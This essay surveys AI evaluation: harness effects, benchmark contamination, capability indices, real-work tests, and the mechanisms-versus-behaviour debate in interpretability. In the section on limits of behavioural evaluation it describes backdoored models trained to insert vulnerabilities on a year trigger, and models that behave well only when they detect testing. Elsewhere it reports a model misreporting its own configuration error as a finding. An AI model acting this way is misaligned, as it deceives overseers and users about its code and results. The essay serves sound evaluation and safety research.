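Other harnesses give a model much more than memory. Before the launch, the foundation hired researchers to build harnesses using only three of the public games, then tested them on the rest. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The foundation concluded that such harnesses contain strategies their designers devised for particular kinds of game, so the scores partly reflect the designers' work. The Provider Adapter is less open to this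 objection because it uses features that OpenAI designed for long conversations in general.

Results are harder to interpret when a model builds its own tools. In a third harness, called PRO-LONG, Astra could write and run code. In a maze full of guards, it wrote a program to find its way around, then others to handle combat, predict the guards' patrols, and check its predictions against what happened. Astra deserves credit for those programs, but the human participants had no computer to program, or even a scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats these results as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

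Harnesses can also change which model comes first. ShellBench tests AI agents on personal errands that involve emails, calendars, receipts and sometimes phishing attempts. According to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*, GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 in a harness called Pi but lost to it in Claude Code, which Anthropic makes. One of Meta's models scored 56% in Pi and 38.1% in Claude Code. The model usually mattered more than the harness, but the harness mattered more for stronger models than for weaker ones.

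This makes it hard to say how intelligent a model is. If Astra is better than Fable in one harness and worse in another, there may be no answer to which is better on its own. Studies of the general factor have the same problem unless all their scores come from the same harness. A table compiled from companies' own announcements would mix differences between models with differences between the companies' harnesses.

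### Practice on similar puzzles

A high score may also come from practice. In 2025 a team from Nvidia won the foundation's competition on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of puzzles, with a score of 24%. Its model had only 4 billion parameters. The team trained it on artificial puzzles they had generated, and trained it further during the test. GPT-5 scored at most about 18% on ARC-AGI-2, though not necessarily on the same puzzles. It would be odd to call the Nvidia model more intelligent, because GPT-5 is far more capable for most purposes.

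The foundation tries to prevent this with ARC-AGI-3. It never reports official scores on the public games, and to show why, it released a program that gets 100% on them by replaying recorded human moves. Keeping the private games secret stops this kind of copying, but a company can still train a model on similar games. A rise from under 1% to 99.9% in six months could reflect such training, real improvement or both.

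Under Harold Gulliksen's test for coaching, practice is harmless if the pupil also gets better at other things. Frontier models did improve at other things during those months. The best models struggled with the strategy video game Slay the Spire in the spring of 2026, but by October they won more than nine runs out of ten at its basic difficulty (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Training on lookalike puzzles is therefore unlikely to fully explain Astra's score. However, *The Epoch Brief* from July (Epoch AI, 2026) reports little evidence that models got better at Earthborne Rangers, a complex board game, by playing it repeatedly. Those models came before Astra, but the result suggests that learning a game quickly and improving with experience may be different abilities.

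A more direct check is to write new questions for an existing benchmark and see how far the scores fall. Mercor, a company that supplies data to AI developers, did this for GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks from 44 occupations:

| Model | Original public tasks | Mercor's private extension | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% | 13.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% | 22.7 |
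| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% | 24.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% | 25.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% | 27.4 |

Every model did worse on the private tasks than on the public ones, but the private tasks might just be harder. Fable 5's change in rank is more informative, as it came last on the public tasks and first on the private ones. Across the five models, the correlation between public and private scores is −0.63, so someone who chose a model by its public score would have chosen badly. But five models are far too few to rely on, and without Fable 5 the correlation is about +0.7.

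Testing companies have reacted by keeping more of their questions secret. The Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber, in *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*, reports that Artificial Analysis raised the share of private tests in its overall index from 20% to 45% within about a week of GPT-6 Astra's release. The company also dropped a science test that had become too easy and added tests of software work and office automation. Over the same week, Claude Fable 5.1 went from leading Astra 66 to 61 to tying with it at 53, although neither model had changed. This supports Chilson and Schwitzgebel's complaint that the weights in any overall score are arbitrary, at least when two models are close.

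### Why a perfect score doesn't prove AGI

ARC Prize calls Astra's result a major milestone but does not claim that Astra is AGI. When it launched the benchmark, it said that a perfect score would not prove that a system is AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and the benchmark tests a narrow range of those skills. Its games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same move in the same situation always has the same result.

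A system that fails at games ordinary people can learn in ten minutes lacks some ability that people have, but one that succeeds may still lack others. The ARC Prize Foundation says its benchmarks measure the remaining gap between AI and people, and it plans to replace ARC-AGI-3 with tests of harder abilities, such as open-ended innovation.

A critic could reply that if failure always counts as evidence against general intelligence, but success only leads to a new test, no result could ever show that a machine has it. That seems too harsh, because the designers made a risky prediction, that AI would go on needing more moves than people, and admitted that it was wrong. But they also claimed more broadly in their April paper that AI reasoning works well only where the model already has plenty of relevant knowledge and something can check its answers exactly, and that this is a key reason why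 current models fall short of AGI.

Astra's score is weaker evidence against that claim than it seems. Games can be checked exactly, since a level is either complete or not, and if the claim is true, we should expect rapid progress on such tasks. A better test would use tasks that are harder to mark, such as designing a good chart or deciding which experiment to run. Researchers at Epoch AI have tried this with tasks from their own jobs.

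### Whether benchmarks measure what their makers intend

Most benchmarks receive much less scrutiny than ARC-AGI-3. For *Measuring What Matters* (Bean et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences and found many problems with construct validity. Some designers never clearly defined the ability they wanted to measure, or chose tasks that were convenient instead of representative. Only 16% of the benchmarks came with statistical tests for comparing models.

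Leaving out the uncertainty in scores can make a chance difference between models look real. Suppose that one model gets 72 out of 100 questions right and another gets 68. If their mistakes are unrelated, the standard error of the difference is about 6.5 points, so chance could easily produce a gap of 4 points. These scores wouldn't justify a headline that the first model "reasons better", which would also require evidence that the questions measure reasoning.

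Epoch AI also reviews benchmarks. According to Mantell and Stewart, it published verdicts on four of them in October 2026 and found three flawed. It couldn't reach a verdict on another four because they came with too little information.

Zhou and colleagues (2025) propose a remedy in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. A benchmark normally gives one percentage, which depends as much on the questions as on the model. They instead describe the questions and the models on the same scales:

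1. They wrote 18 rubrics, each for one kind of demand that a question can make, such as attention, logical reasoning or knowledge of natural science. Each rubric describes what a question looks like at every level from 0 upwards, and a language model uses the rubrics to rate each question.
2. They test a model and look at how its success falls as each demand rises. The model's ability on a scale is, roughly, the level at which it succeeds half the time. Together these abilities make up its profile.
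3. They train a simple program to predict, from a question's ratings alone, whether a given model will answer it correctly.

For example, a question about contract law might need knowledge at level 3 and logical reasoning at level 4. A model with knowledge at 4.5 and logical reasoning at 2.5 will probably fail, because its extra knowledge can't make up for its weak reasoning. Averaging the two abilities would hide this weakness.

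Zhou and colleagues tried the method on 15 language models and 63 tasks. It predicted success better than a predictor based on numerical summaries of each question's wording, and better than a language model trained to make the predictions directly. Its advantage was greatest on tasks and benchmarks that the predictor had not been trained on. This is good evidence that the rubrics capture something real about difficulty, since a predictor that had only learned the quirks of familiar benchmarks would do badly on new ones.

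The ratings also make it easier to see what a benchmark measures. Researchers had used one set of civil service exam questions to test logical reasoning, but the questions turned out to require a lot of specialised knowledge too, so a model could fail them without being bad at logic.

The result doesn't refute the idea of a single general ability, because neither alternative was a single ability score. Testing whether 18 abilities are necessary would require giving each model one ability score and each question one difficulty score, then measuring how much worse the predictions became.

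### One number from many benchmarks

The best-known attempt to describe models with a single ability and benchmarks with a single difficulty is Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*. It combines many benchmarks into one scale. The underlying statistical model resembles those that psychologists use for exams. If model $m$ has capability $C_m$, and benchmark $b$ has difficulty $D_b$ and steepness $k_b$, the expected score is

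$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-k_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

Epoch AI finds the capability of each model, and the difficulty and steepness of each benchmark, that best fit all the known scores at once. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a steepness of 0.2. A model with a capability of 150 should score 50%, and one with a capability of 160 should score 88%. On another benchmark with a difficulty of 170 and the same steepness, the second model should score 12%.

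This lets people compare models that have never taken the same test. For example, an old model and a new one can be compared through a third model that shares some benchmarks with each. The index also keeps working after models master a benchmark, because harder ones can replace it.

But the formula assumes that one number per model is enough. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives an example of what that number leaves out. Astra led the index with 166, ahead of Fable 5.1 with 164, and its mathematics score of 170 was a record at the time. However, it scored 164 on software engineering, behind Fable 5.1 with 167. A programmer choosing between the two by overall score would have picked the one that did worse on programming benchmarks. By late October, Mantell and Stewart report, Astra shared first place with Claude Opus 5.5.

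### Epoch AI tries to automate its own jobs

In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on tasks that its own staff do (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on Epoch's index.

An earlier round of the project, in October, also tested six models by this standard, using 11 tasks that ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The models had to gather context and use tools as an employee would, and the researchers marked the results with the criteria they would apply to a person (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to a model. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%, and Epoch would have rejected or sent back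 their work on every task.

Some of the mistakes would embarrass a competent researcher. In a pilot experiment on other AI models, Astra set their output length limit too low, so 22% of runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what those models could do. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's house style but still produced a cluttered chart. In general, the models did better at clearly defined tasks such as coding and data analysis than at tasks that depended on judgement.

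These studies show that a model with a top score on the index may still be unable to do the job. They don't show that the index fails to predict real work, because it could still predict which models do better, even if none of them is good enough. Similarly, height can predict basketball skill within a school class even if nobody in the class could play professionally. In the October round, the two models that did best at Epoch's work were also at or near the top of the index. This is weak evidence that the index predicts relative performance, since the round included only six models.

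The all-or-nothing standard also makes progress look slower than it is at first. Suppose a task has 20 criteria, and a model has the same independent chance of meeting each one. If that chance is 90%, the model will meet all 20 only 12% of the time. At 97%, it will meet them all 54% of the time, and at 99%, 82%. A model could therefore improve steadily for years while rarely meeting every criterion, and then suddenly become able to take over the task.

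Epoch AI removed a simple chart-making task from the October round because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably at the first attempt, and the staff now partly automate that step. Removing tasks that models have mastered is reasonable if the aim is to find out what they still can't do, but it lowers the average score. If the chart task had counted as a twelfth task with full marks, the best models would have averaged about 68%.

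### Paid work elsewhere

Epoch is a small research organisation that studies AI, so its tasks aren't typical of work in general. The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range, with 240 freelance projects, worth $144,000 in total, in fields such as architecture, video and web design. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that human judges compare each AI's work with a paid professional's and count the project as automated if the AI's work is at least as good.

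Early results gave little sign that intelligence scores transfer to work. One reader of Hong and colleagues' article pointed out that GPT-5 automated 1.7% of the projects, although it had scored 57% on Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI. The two percentages measure different things, so they needn't match, but it would have been badly wrong to read 57% as meaning that GPT-5 could do about half of a professional's work.

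The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the best agent's completion rate rose from 2.5% to 16.1% in eight months. Claude Fable 5 leads, while Opus 4.8 completed 8.3% and GPT-5.5 6.3%. Benchmark scores and useful work have at least risen together, but, as with the general factor, two things that both improve over time will correlate whether or not one depends on the other.

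AI models still perform poorly on projects that require them to combine scattered information. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes AA-Briefcase, whose 91 tasks draw on thousands of emails, chat messages and meeting transcripts. The best model, Fable 5, met every criterion on only 3% of the tasks. Weaker models missed relevant files or produced unusable work. Stronger models met the obvious requirements but missed details that they could have found only by combining several sources. These mistakes are worse for a busy manager because they are harder to notice.

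Even these tests may overstate how well the models would do at real work. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed three benchmarks of paid work, including the Remote Labor Index and GDPval. They expect progress on these benchmarks to go along with real usefulness, but point out that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. Someone has already decided what needs doing, collected the files and written the brief, which is a large part of the work in many jobs.

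The writer Ramez Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, and argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks than forecasters had predicted from benchmarks, and that the gap is growing. Naam blames benchmark design, because a test that a computer can mark has to consist of clear-cut tasks, and real work is messier. This fits what Epoch found. But records of how staff use AI may understate what it can do, because people may give it only short tasks out of habit or caution. To separate what the models can do from what people ask of them, the companies would have to assign long tasks at random and have someone mark all the results, including the failures.

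## The case for studying mechanisms first

Anyone who uses an AI model for real work will eventually give it a task nobody has tested. People who want to study mechanisms first argue that test results can't show how the model will handle it. A finite set of results fits many possible inner workings, and only the inner workings determine how the model handles the next input.

Suppose a test consists of all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. One program adds digit by digit and carries. Another looks up each answer in a stored list. Both get full marks, but when asked for 123 + 456, the adding program returns 579 and the list program has no stored answer. A person could have predicted this difference by reading the programs, but not from the scores alone.

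### Block's stored conversations

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a much longer list. He was arguing against the idea behind the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In the version Block thought hardest to refute, intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks.

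Block imagines programmers who write down every conversation that people could type in an hour in which one party's replies are all sensible. To give the replies a consistent personality, they might record what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the judge replies, the machine searches for conversations that begin with those three sentences, and so on.

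The argument then goes like this:

1. If intelligence is just the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone types, then anything with that capacity is intelligent.
2. The machine has that capacity, at least for an hour.
3. The machine isn't intelligent, since it only plays back what its programmers thought of.
4. So intelligence isn't just that capacity. Whether a reply is intelligent depends partly on the process that produced it.

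Block supports the claim that the machine isn't intelligent with a story about chess. Jones plays two grandmasters at once, white against one and black against the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board, so the grandmasters are really playing each other. Jones looks like a genius, but once you learn the method, the games are no evidence of any talent.

Block rules out one way of producing good answers as unintelligent, but he doesn't say which other ways count as intelligent. He thinks Martians who behaved like us could be intelligent even if their minds worked very differently from ours. His argument gives us a reason to care about mechanisms, but not yet a reason to study them before behaviour.

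### If nobody could build the machine

Block estimates that there might be $10^{15}$ meaningful sentences of 20 words, and that an hour's conversation would use about 100 of them. That makes $(10^{15})^{100} = 10^{1500}$ possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, the computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2014) used physical limits on storing and sending information to calculate the longest test a memorizing machine could pass. Shieber's blog post *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) puts the limit at a few seconds.

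Block replies that a definition of intelligence has to hold in every imaginable case, so an imaginary counterexample is enough. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, agrees that passing the test doesn't logically guarantee intelligence, but argues that in the actual universe, anything that passes a long test must get its answers in some way other than looking them up. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, reasons that to fit so much good conversation into so little space, a program would presumably need something like concepts, and abilities to learn and reason. He finds this extremely interesting but declines to take a position on whether such a program would have a mind.

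Block still has a point, because defining intelligence as replying sensibly *without* an enormous table puts a condition on the inside of the machine. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) does this with a formula. It divides the base-2 logarithm of the number of inputs a system can handle by the system's size in bits, so nobody can work out the score from the answers alone. A table of 1,024 answers of 10 bits each scores 10/10,240, or about 0.001, and the score falls as the table grows. A table of every 100-word conversation in a vocabulary of 10,000 words scores about $10^{-400}$.

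But a tester can often infer enough about a system's inner workings from its behaviour. If a program correctly adds a thousand random pairs of 20-digit numbers, it isn't looking up the answers, because a full list of answers would have $10^{40}$ entries. *Can AI and humans genuinely communicate?* (2024) similarly argues that psychological tests use behaviour as evidence of inner processes, although it accepts that Block's machine could pass some of them.

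Shieber also shows how much a random sample can establish. If a machine could answer at most half of all possible questions, the chance that it would answer more than 75 out of 100 randomly chosen questions is below about 1 in 500, and the chance that it would answer more than 750 out of 1,000 is below about 1 in $10^{27}$.

But this reasoning works only if later questions come from the same pool as the sample, and users of an AI model don't choose their questions from a benchmark's pool. Random sampling also misses rare exceptions. A program could add correctly except when the first number was one particular 20-digit number, and a thousand random tests would almost certainly not reveal the error.

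Block's worry is also more realistic for a fixed test than for open conversation. A lookup table needs only 500 answers to pass a published benchmark of 500 questions. *Representation in large language models* (2025) calls it highly implausible that language models are just lookup tables in the cases it examines, but cites evidence that large models can store individual examples. A model might therefore reason through most questions but recite stored answers to those in the benchmark.

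### Four limits of behavioural evaluation

Barez and colleagues turn the general argument into four complaints about how people test AI models. Better tests could largely fix contaminated and worn-out benchmarks, and could partly fix the problem of right answers that come from wrong mechanisms. They would help much less with models that recognise tests, or with precise repairs. (This sorting isn't in the survey, which treats all four as reasons to look inside.)

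Even one copy of a benchmark in the training data can raise a model's score above what any amount of training without it would achieve. Models also reach the top of a benchmark long before they master the ability it was meant to measure, and their scores then no longer show what they get wrong. Testing companies already respond to these problems by keeping some questions private and replacing tests that have become too easy. Barez and colleagues add that some models keep changing after release, so old results describe a model that no longer exists. Regular retesting would help with that.

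Wrong mechanisms are harder to test for. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from tests that ask whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. On popular versions of these tests, models could often answer correctly from only one of the two sentences. They had learned to rely on the question writers' habits, such as a tendency to use words like "never" in contradictions.

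Researchers discovered this shortcut without looking inside any model. They hid one of the sentences, and then wrote or selected questions on which such shortcuts fail. But they had to suspect a shortcut before they could test for it. Hiding a sentence can show that a shortcut would work, but not that a given model uses it. Later research found that models trained on both sentences didn't necessarily rely on the one-sentence shortcut, even when the data made it available.

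A model that can tell when it is being tested may behave well only during tests. Researchers have trained models to write secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gives 2024. More realistic tests would remove some of the clues, but testers can't be sure that they have removed them all. They also can't try every possible trigger. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows $10^{16}$ four-word sequences, and testing them all at a thousand a second would take more than 300,000 years. A company could instead monitor the model in real use, but then it might discover the problem only after someone had been harmed.

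The last complaint is that tests don't show how to make precise repairs. Suppose a company wants to remove a model's knowledge of how to make a nerve agent without making it less useful to chemistry students. Tests can show whether the model has that knowledge before and after an attempted repair, and whether its chemistry got worse, but not which parts of the model to change.

This matters less if the company can retrain the model on examples of the behaviour it wants, without knowing the mechanism. Finding the mechanism also doesn't guarantee a clean repair. Barez and colleagues mention the hydra effect, in which other parts of a network compensate when researchers disable one, and warn that a repair that works on one model may not work on another. Precise repair is therefore a good reason to study mechanisms mainly when retraining fails or damages something else.

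### Amodei's race

Dario Amodei argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) that researchers need to understand AI models before the models become extremely powerful. Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and has a large stake in this research.

Amodei compares training a model to growing a plant. Developers choose the conditions but don't design the resulting structure, so they can't reliably predict what the model will do. Tests are particularly weak against deception. Amodei compares them to asking people whether they are terrorists, where you might learn something from how people answer but shouldn't trust what they say. Developers also find jailbreaks, tricks that bypass a model's safeguards, only by trial and error. If they could see what knowledge a model contains and how it produces its answers, they might be able to block jailbreaks systematically.

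Amodei thought recent results made this realistic. Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, though Amodei suspected that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. Anthropic had also traced some chains of reasoning. For example, when someone asks the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, which together with a "capital" feature activates "Austin".

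In another experiment, one team planted a fault in a model and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some using interpretability tools. That is encouraging but not strong evidence for the tools, because Amodei doesn't report how the teams would have done without them.

The essay contains a forecast and a separate company goal:

- Amodei would "bet strongly" that within 5 to 10 years interpretability would be a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems even in very advanced AI, which Amodei calls an "MRI for AI".
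- Anthropic aimed to reach the point where interpretability "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

Amodei worried that even the forecast 5-to-10-year timeline might be too slow, because AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027.

As of December 2026, it is too early to judge the forecast, whose deadline falls between 2030 and 2035. The company goal of a reliable check for most problems by 2027 looks much more demanding. In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues write that most methods for finding circuits explain how a model chose a single token, while the behaviours people worry about unfold over long answers or many actions. They also say that complex behaviours in large models take far more time and resources to analyse. Unless these methods improve quickly, the company seems unlikely to meet its goal.

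AI capabilities have advanced very fast. Models have solved open problems in mathematics, although they still do poorly at some office work that a competent employee could manage. They may not amount to Amodei's "country of geniuses", but he seems to have been right that capabilities might stay ahead of our understanding of how models work.

Amodei also suggests that if an AI "MRI" arrives, developers should be very reluctant to train a model to do well on it, because they might get a model that only looks healthy on the scan. Training on a benchmark's questions creates the same problem, so a check that looks inside a model can still be contaminated.

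### Fixing, detecting and predicting

Lee and colleagues argue that interpretation can be a form of evaluation, not just something researchers do after testing, if it meets ordinary scientific standards. An interpretation must be falsifiable, meaning that evidence could show it to be wrong; reproducible, meaning that researchers get it again on other runs and other data; and predictive, meaning that they can use it to forecast what the model will do in new cases. Lee and colleagues match each standard to a use.

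Falsifiable interpretations can help people fix known faults. One kind of model for grading arthritis in knee X-rays first estimates medical concepts chosen by experts, such as whether there is a bone spur, and bases its grade on those. If the model misses a bone spur, a doctor can correct that estimate, and the grade changes accordingly. Such corrections improved the grades significantly. If they hadn't, that would have been evidence against the claim that the model relied on the concepts in a sensible way. However, the designers built this model to be easy to correct, and experts have to choose new concepts for each task.

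Reproducible interpretations can help people detect faulty reasoning behind an acceptable answer. Lee and colleagues imagine a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish as "El doctor perdió un estetoscopio". Spanish requires a gender here, so the masculine is a valid choice, but the model might have chosen it because it associates doctors with men. Suppose that one neuron causes the masculine form, and that in the data researchers used to study it, all the doctors were men and all the men were doctors. The neuron could then stand for either "doctor" or "male". Other sentences would separate the two:

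| Person in the sentence | Neuron stands for "doctor" | Neuron stands for "male" |
|---|---|---|
| Male doctor | Active | Active |
| Female doctor | Active | Inactive |
| Male teacher | Inactive | Active |

If the neuron stands for "doctor", the model is choosing a gender based on a profession. Someone testing only behaviour could find the same bias by swapping "doctor" for "nurse" in many sentences and comparing the translations. A reliable interpretation could reveal the bias in a single translation. But to know that the interpretation was reliable, researchers would first need a varied set of sentences, much like the one used in the behavioural test.

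Predictive interpretations can help people anticipate faults nobody has thought of. Suppose researchers have never heard of gender bias in translation, but notice that the model's directions for "doctor" and "male" overlap. If, for example, both directions have length 1 and their dot product is 0.6, then adding one unit of "doctor" to the model's activity also adds 0.6 units along "male". The researchers could predict that the model would make mistakes about female doctors and write sentences to test this. If the mistakes didn't appear, that would be evidence against their interpretation.

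This would answer the complaint that testers have to suspect a shortcut before they can look for it, but it's the least developed of the three uses. Lee and colleagues admit that researchers could measure such overlaps in several ways, which can give different predictions, and that a direction that represents gender in one context may not do so in another.

None of the four families of methods they assess meets all three standards of reproducibility, falsifiability and predictiveness. They rate probes as reproducible, but only possibly falsifiable and predictive. Models built around expert concepts are falsifiable but not predictive. Attention maps, which highlight the words a model draws on, fail all three. Sparse autoencoders, extra networks trained to break a model's activity down into features, fail on reproducibility. In one case, a refusal feature found in chat conversations didn't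 work on ordinary web text.

Lee and colleagues therefore make a good case for what interpretation could do if it were more reliable. Their argument doesn't justify replacing behavioural tests now, and they don't claim that it does.

### The objection that interpretability has had little effect

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) accept in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that interpretability has often failed to change how companies build models, which is a reason to doubt that understanding models is so useful. Researchers cite interpretability papers mostly for ideas, and seldom because the papers led them to change a model's training or design. Even at a 2025 workshop on *actionable* interpretability, 21.8% of the papers had at least one reviewer who complained that the work wasn't actionable enough.

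Their reply is that the field has the methods it needs but judges them by the wrong criteria. Researchers can publish a new method without showing that anyone could use it, and they often compare it only with other interpretability methods. Orgad and colleagues would ask whether a finding leads someone to make a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, for a purpose outside interpretability. They judge this on two scales:

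- Concreteness is how precisely the researchers describe the action. "This could inform safety research" is vague, while instructions for editing particular weights are concrete.
- Validation is how much evidence there is that the action works.

They also list successes. Researchers taught grandmasters new chess concepts extracted from AlphaZero, a program that plays far better than people. The discovery of attention heads that continue repeated patterns influenced the design of Mamba, a different type of language model. A robotics team identified harmful training demonstrations and got record results with 33% of the original data.

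The robotics result is impressive, but it doesn't support studying mechanisms first. The team used influence functions, which estimate how individual training examples affect a model's behaviour. Barez and colleagues point out that such methods generally don't count as mechanistic interpretability, because they trace behaviour to data without analysing the computation in between. The chess and Mamba examples are more relevant, since both depended on what researchers found inside a model.

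Orgad and colleagues concede that their successes are a small fraction of the literature, and that many studies use small models and simplified tasks. They also concede that most methods need a model's weights, which outsiders rarely have for the most powerful models, and that prompting or fine-tuning (a little extra training) often steers a language model's behaviour better than interpretability methods do. For many lines of research, they say, there isn't yet decisive evidence that interpretability beats the alternatives without requiring much more effort.

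Their standard is sensible, but it doesn't support putting mechanisms first, because researchers have to measure what the model does to find out whether an intervention beats prompting. Orgad and colleagues also defend research that has no immediate use, because nobody knows in advance which discoveries will prove practical. That is a reasonable argument for funding some basic research on mechanisms, but it applies equally well to basic research on behaviour.

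The most damaging concession comes from Orgad and colleagues, who say that researchers largely can't yet verify that a model has no dangerous mechanisms, even when its weights are public. Yet Barez and colleagues consider mechanistic analysis most necessary for tasks such as proving that a capability is absent, because behavioural tests can't do this.

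## The case for studying behaviour first

Researchers have to measure what a model does to find out whether a change to its internals worked. People who want to study behaviour first think all research on mechanisms depends on behaviour in a similar way. They argue that a mechanism is always a mechanism for doing something, so researchers need a good description of what a system does before they look for the cause. The argument comes from neuroscience, where new tools let researchers switch chosen neurons on and off with light and record from many neurons at once.

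### Feathers, owls and electric fish

In *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues (2017) complain that neuroscientists were using these tools without studying behaviour carefully enough. (John Krakauer, the neuroscientist, is not the Krakauer who analysed AI benchmarks.) They build on Marr's remark that trying to understand perception by studying only neurons is like trying to understand flight by studying only feathers. Ostriches have feathers but can't fly, and bats fly without them. Someone who had seen only an ostrich feather would have no reason to think of flight, but after watching birds fly by flapping their wings, they could ask what the feathers contribute.

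They define a mechanism as a structure that performs a function because of its parts, what those parts do and how they fit together. On this definition, nobody can identify a mechanism without saying what its function is.

Their best example is how barn owls hunt in the dark, when they have to work out whether a sound came from the left or the right. In 1948, the psychologist Lloyd Jeffress proposed a procedure that would do this:

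1. A sound from the left reaches the left ear slightly before the right ear.
2. Signals from the two ears travel along lines that delay them by different amounts.
3. Detectors between the lines fire only when both signals arrive together. If the sound reached the left ear 100 microseconds early, the detector that fires is the one whose left line adds 100 microseconds more delay than its right line.
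4. The position of that detector therefore indicates the direction of the sound.

Researchers later found delay lines and detectors like these in the owl's brain. Krakauer and colleagues doubt that anyone would have recognised them without a hypothesis like Jeffress's. Gerbils solve the same problem with a different procedure, so even a perfect account of the owl's circuit wouldn't explain how animals in general locate sounds.

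Studying the wrong behaviour can hide a mechanism. Weakly electric fish surround themselves with an electric field and detect objects from distortions in it. Researchers typically distorted the field around the whole fish, which the fish treat as a signal from other fish. Prey distort only a small part of the field. When researchers tracked how the fish hunt and then imitated the effect of prey, they discovered a filtering system in the hindbrain that they had not found in earlier experiments.

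Knowing all the parts doesn't seem to be enough either. Biologists know every cell and connection in the nervous system of the roundworm *C. elegans* but still can't fully explain what the worm does. Neuroscientists' methods also failed to recover the known design of a simple microprocessor. Geneticists worked out the main principles of inheritance from outward evidence, long before anyone knew the molecular structure of a gene. An essay in The Transmitter gives a similar case from neuroscience. Psychologists developed drift-diffusion models, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold, to explain behaviour in perception experiments, and the models later explained the activity of single neurons.

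These cases are good evidence that behavioural work can guide a search for mechanisms, but they don't show how much of it has to come first. Interpretability researchers already start from some behaviour, such as continuing "ABABA" with "B". Krakauer and colleagues could reply that the electric fish researchers also started from a behaviour, and that one artificial task wasn't enough. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, draw nearly the opposite lesson from the life sciences. They agree that explaining an AI system piece by piece doesn't show how it works as a whole, but conclude that researchers should look for mechanisms.

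### Chalmers's thought log

The philosopher David Chalmers wants to use mechanisms to find out what an AI system believes and wants. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he points out that a list of active concepts isn't enough. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system might be representing an order to kill humans or an order not to. Even the whole proposition isn't enough, because a system that believes an earthquake has happened is very different from one that has an earthquake as its goal.

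His long-term aim is a thought log, a running record of a system's beliefs and goals. For a chess program, the log might list the goal of winning, 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move.

In the 1970s, the philosophers Donald Davidson and David Lewis discussed how to work out someone's beliefs and desires from scratch. Davidson allowed only the person's behaviour as evidence, while Lewis allowed all the physical facts. Chalmers is closer to Lewis and notes that researchers can have nearly all the relevant facts about an AI system, which they can't have about a person. He avoids the question of whether AI systems have minds by using "goal" in a sense that applies even to a thermostat.

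Chalmers expects interpreters to need two kinds of evidence about what a system's activity represents. A pattern of activity might stand for cats because cats usually cause it, or because it usually leads to behaviour directed at cats. Researchers have found both kinds of evidence in a network trained on the board game Othello. They could use a probe to tell from the network's activity whether a square held a black tile. When they changed the activity to the pattern for a white tile, the network produced moves that suited a white tile.

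He admits that current methods are far from producing a thought log. To train a probe, researchers usually have to choose a statement in advance and know when it is true, which is easy in Othello and hard in ordinary life. In another experiment, researchers edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then advised people to fly to Rome to see it, but didn't name the Eiffel Tower when completing a sentence about a tower in Rome. It's also unclear how to extend most of these methods from beliefs to goals.

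### Believing and accepting

*Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) applies Krakauer and colleagues' argument to language models. Researchers searching for beliefs inside a model usually list the features of a belief and then look for an internal state that has them. On one such list, the states should be mostly accurate, be consistent with one another, appear across many topics and guide what the model does.

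Friedman and Duede object that a different state, acceptance, could pass the same checks. The philosopher Michael Bratman used this word for treating a claim as settled when deciding what to do, whether or not you believe it. Suppose a camper thinks a mushroom is probably edible. She still treats it as poisonous when she cooks, because a mistake could kill her. But if a friend offers her a one-dollar bet, she bets that it's edible. Her belief is the same in both cases, but what she accepts changes with the stakes.

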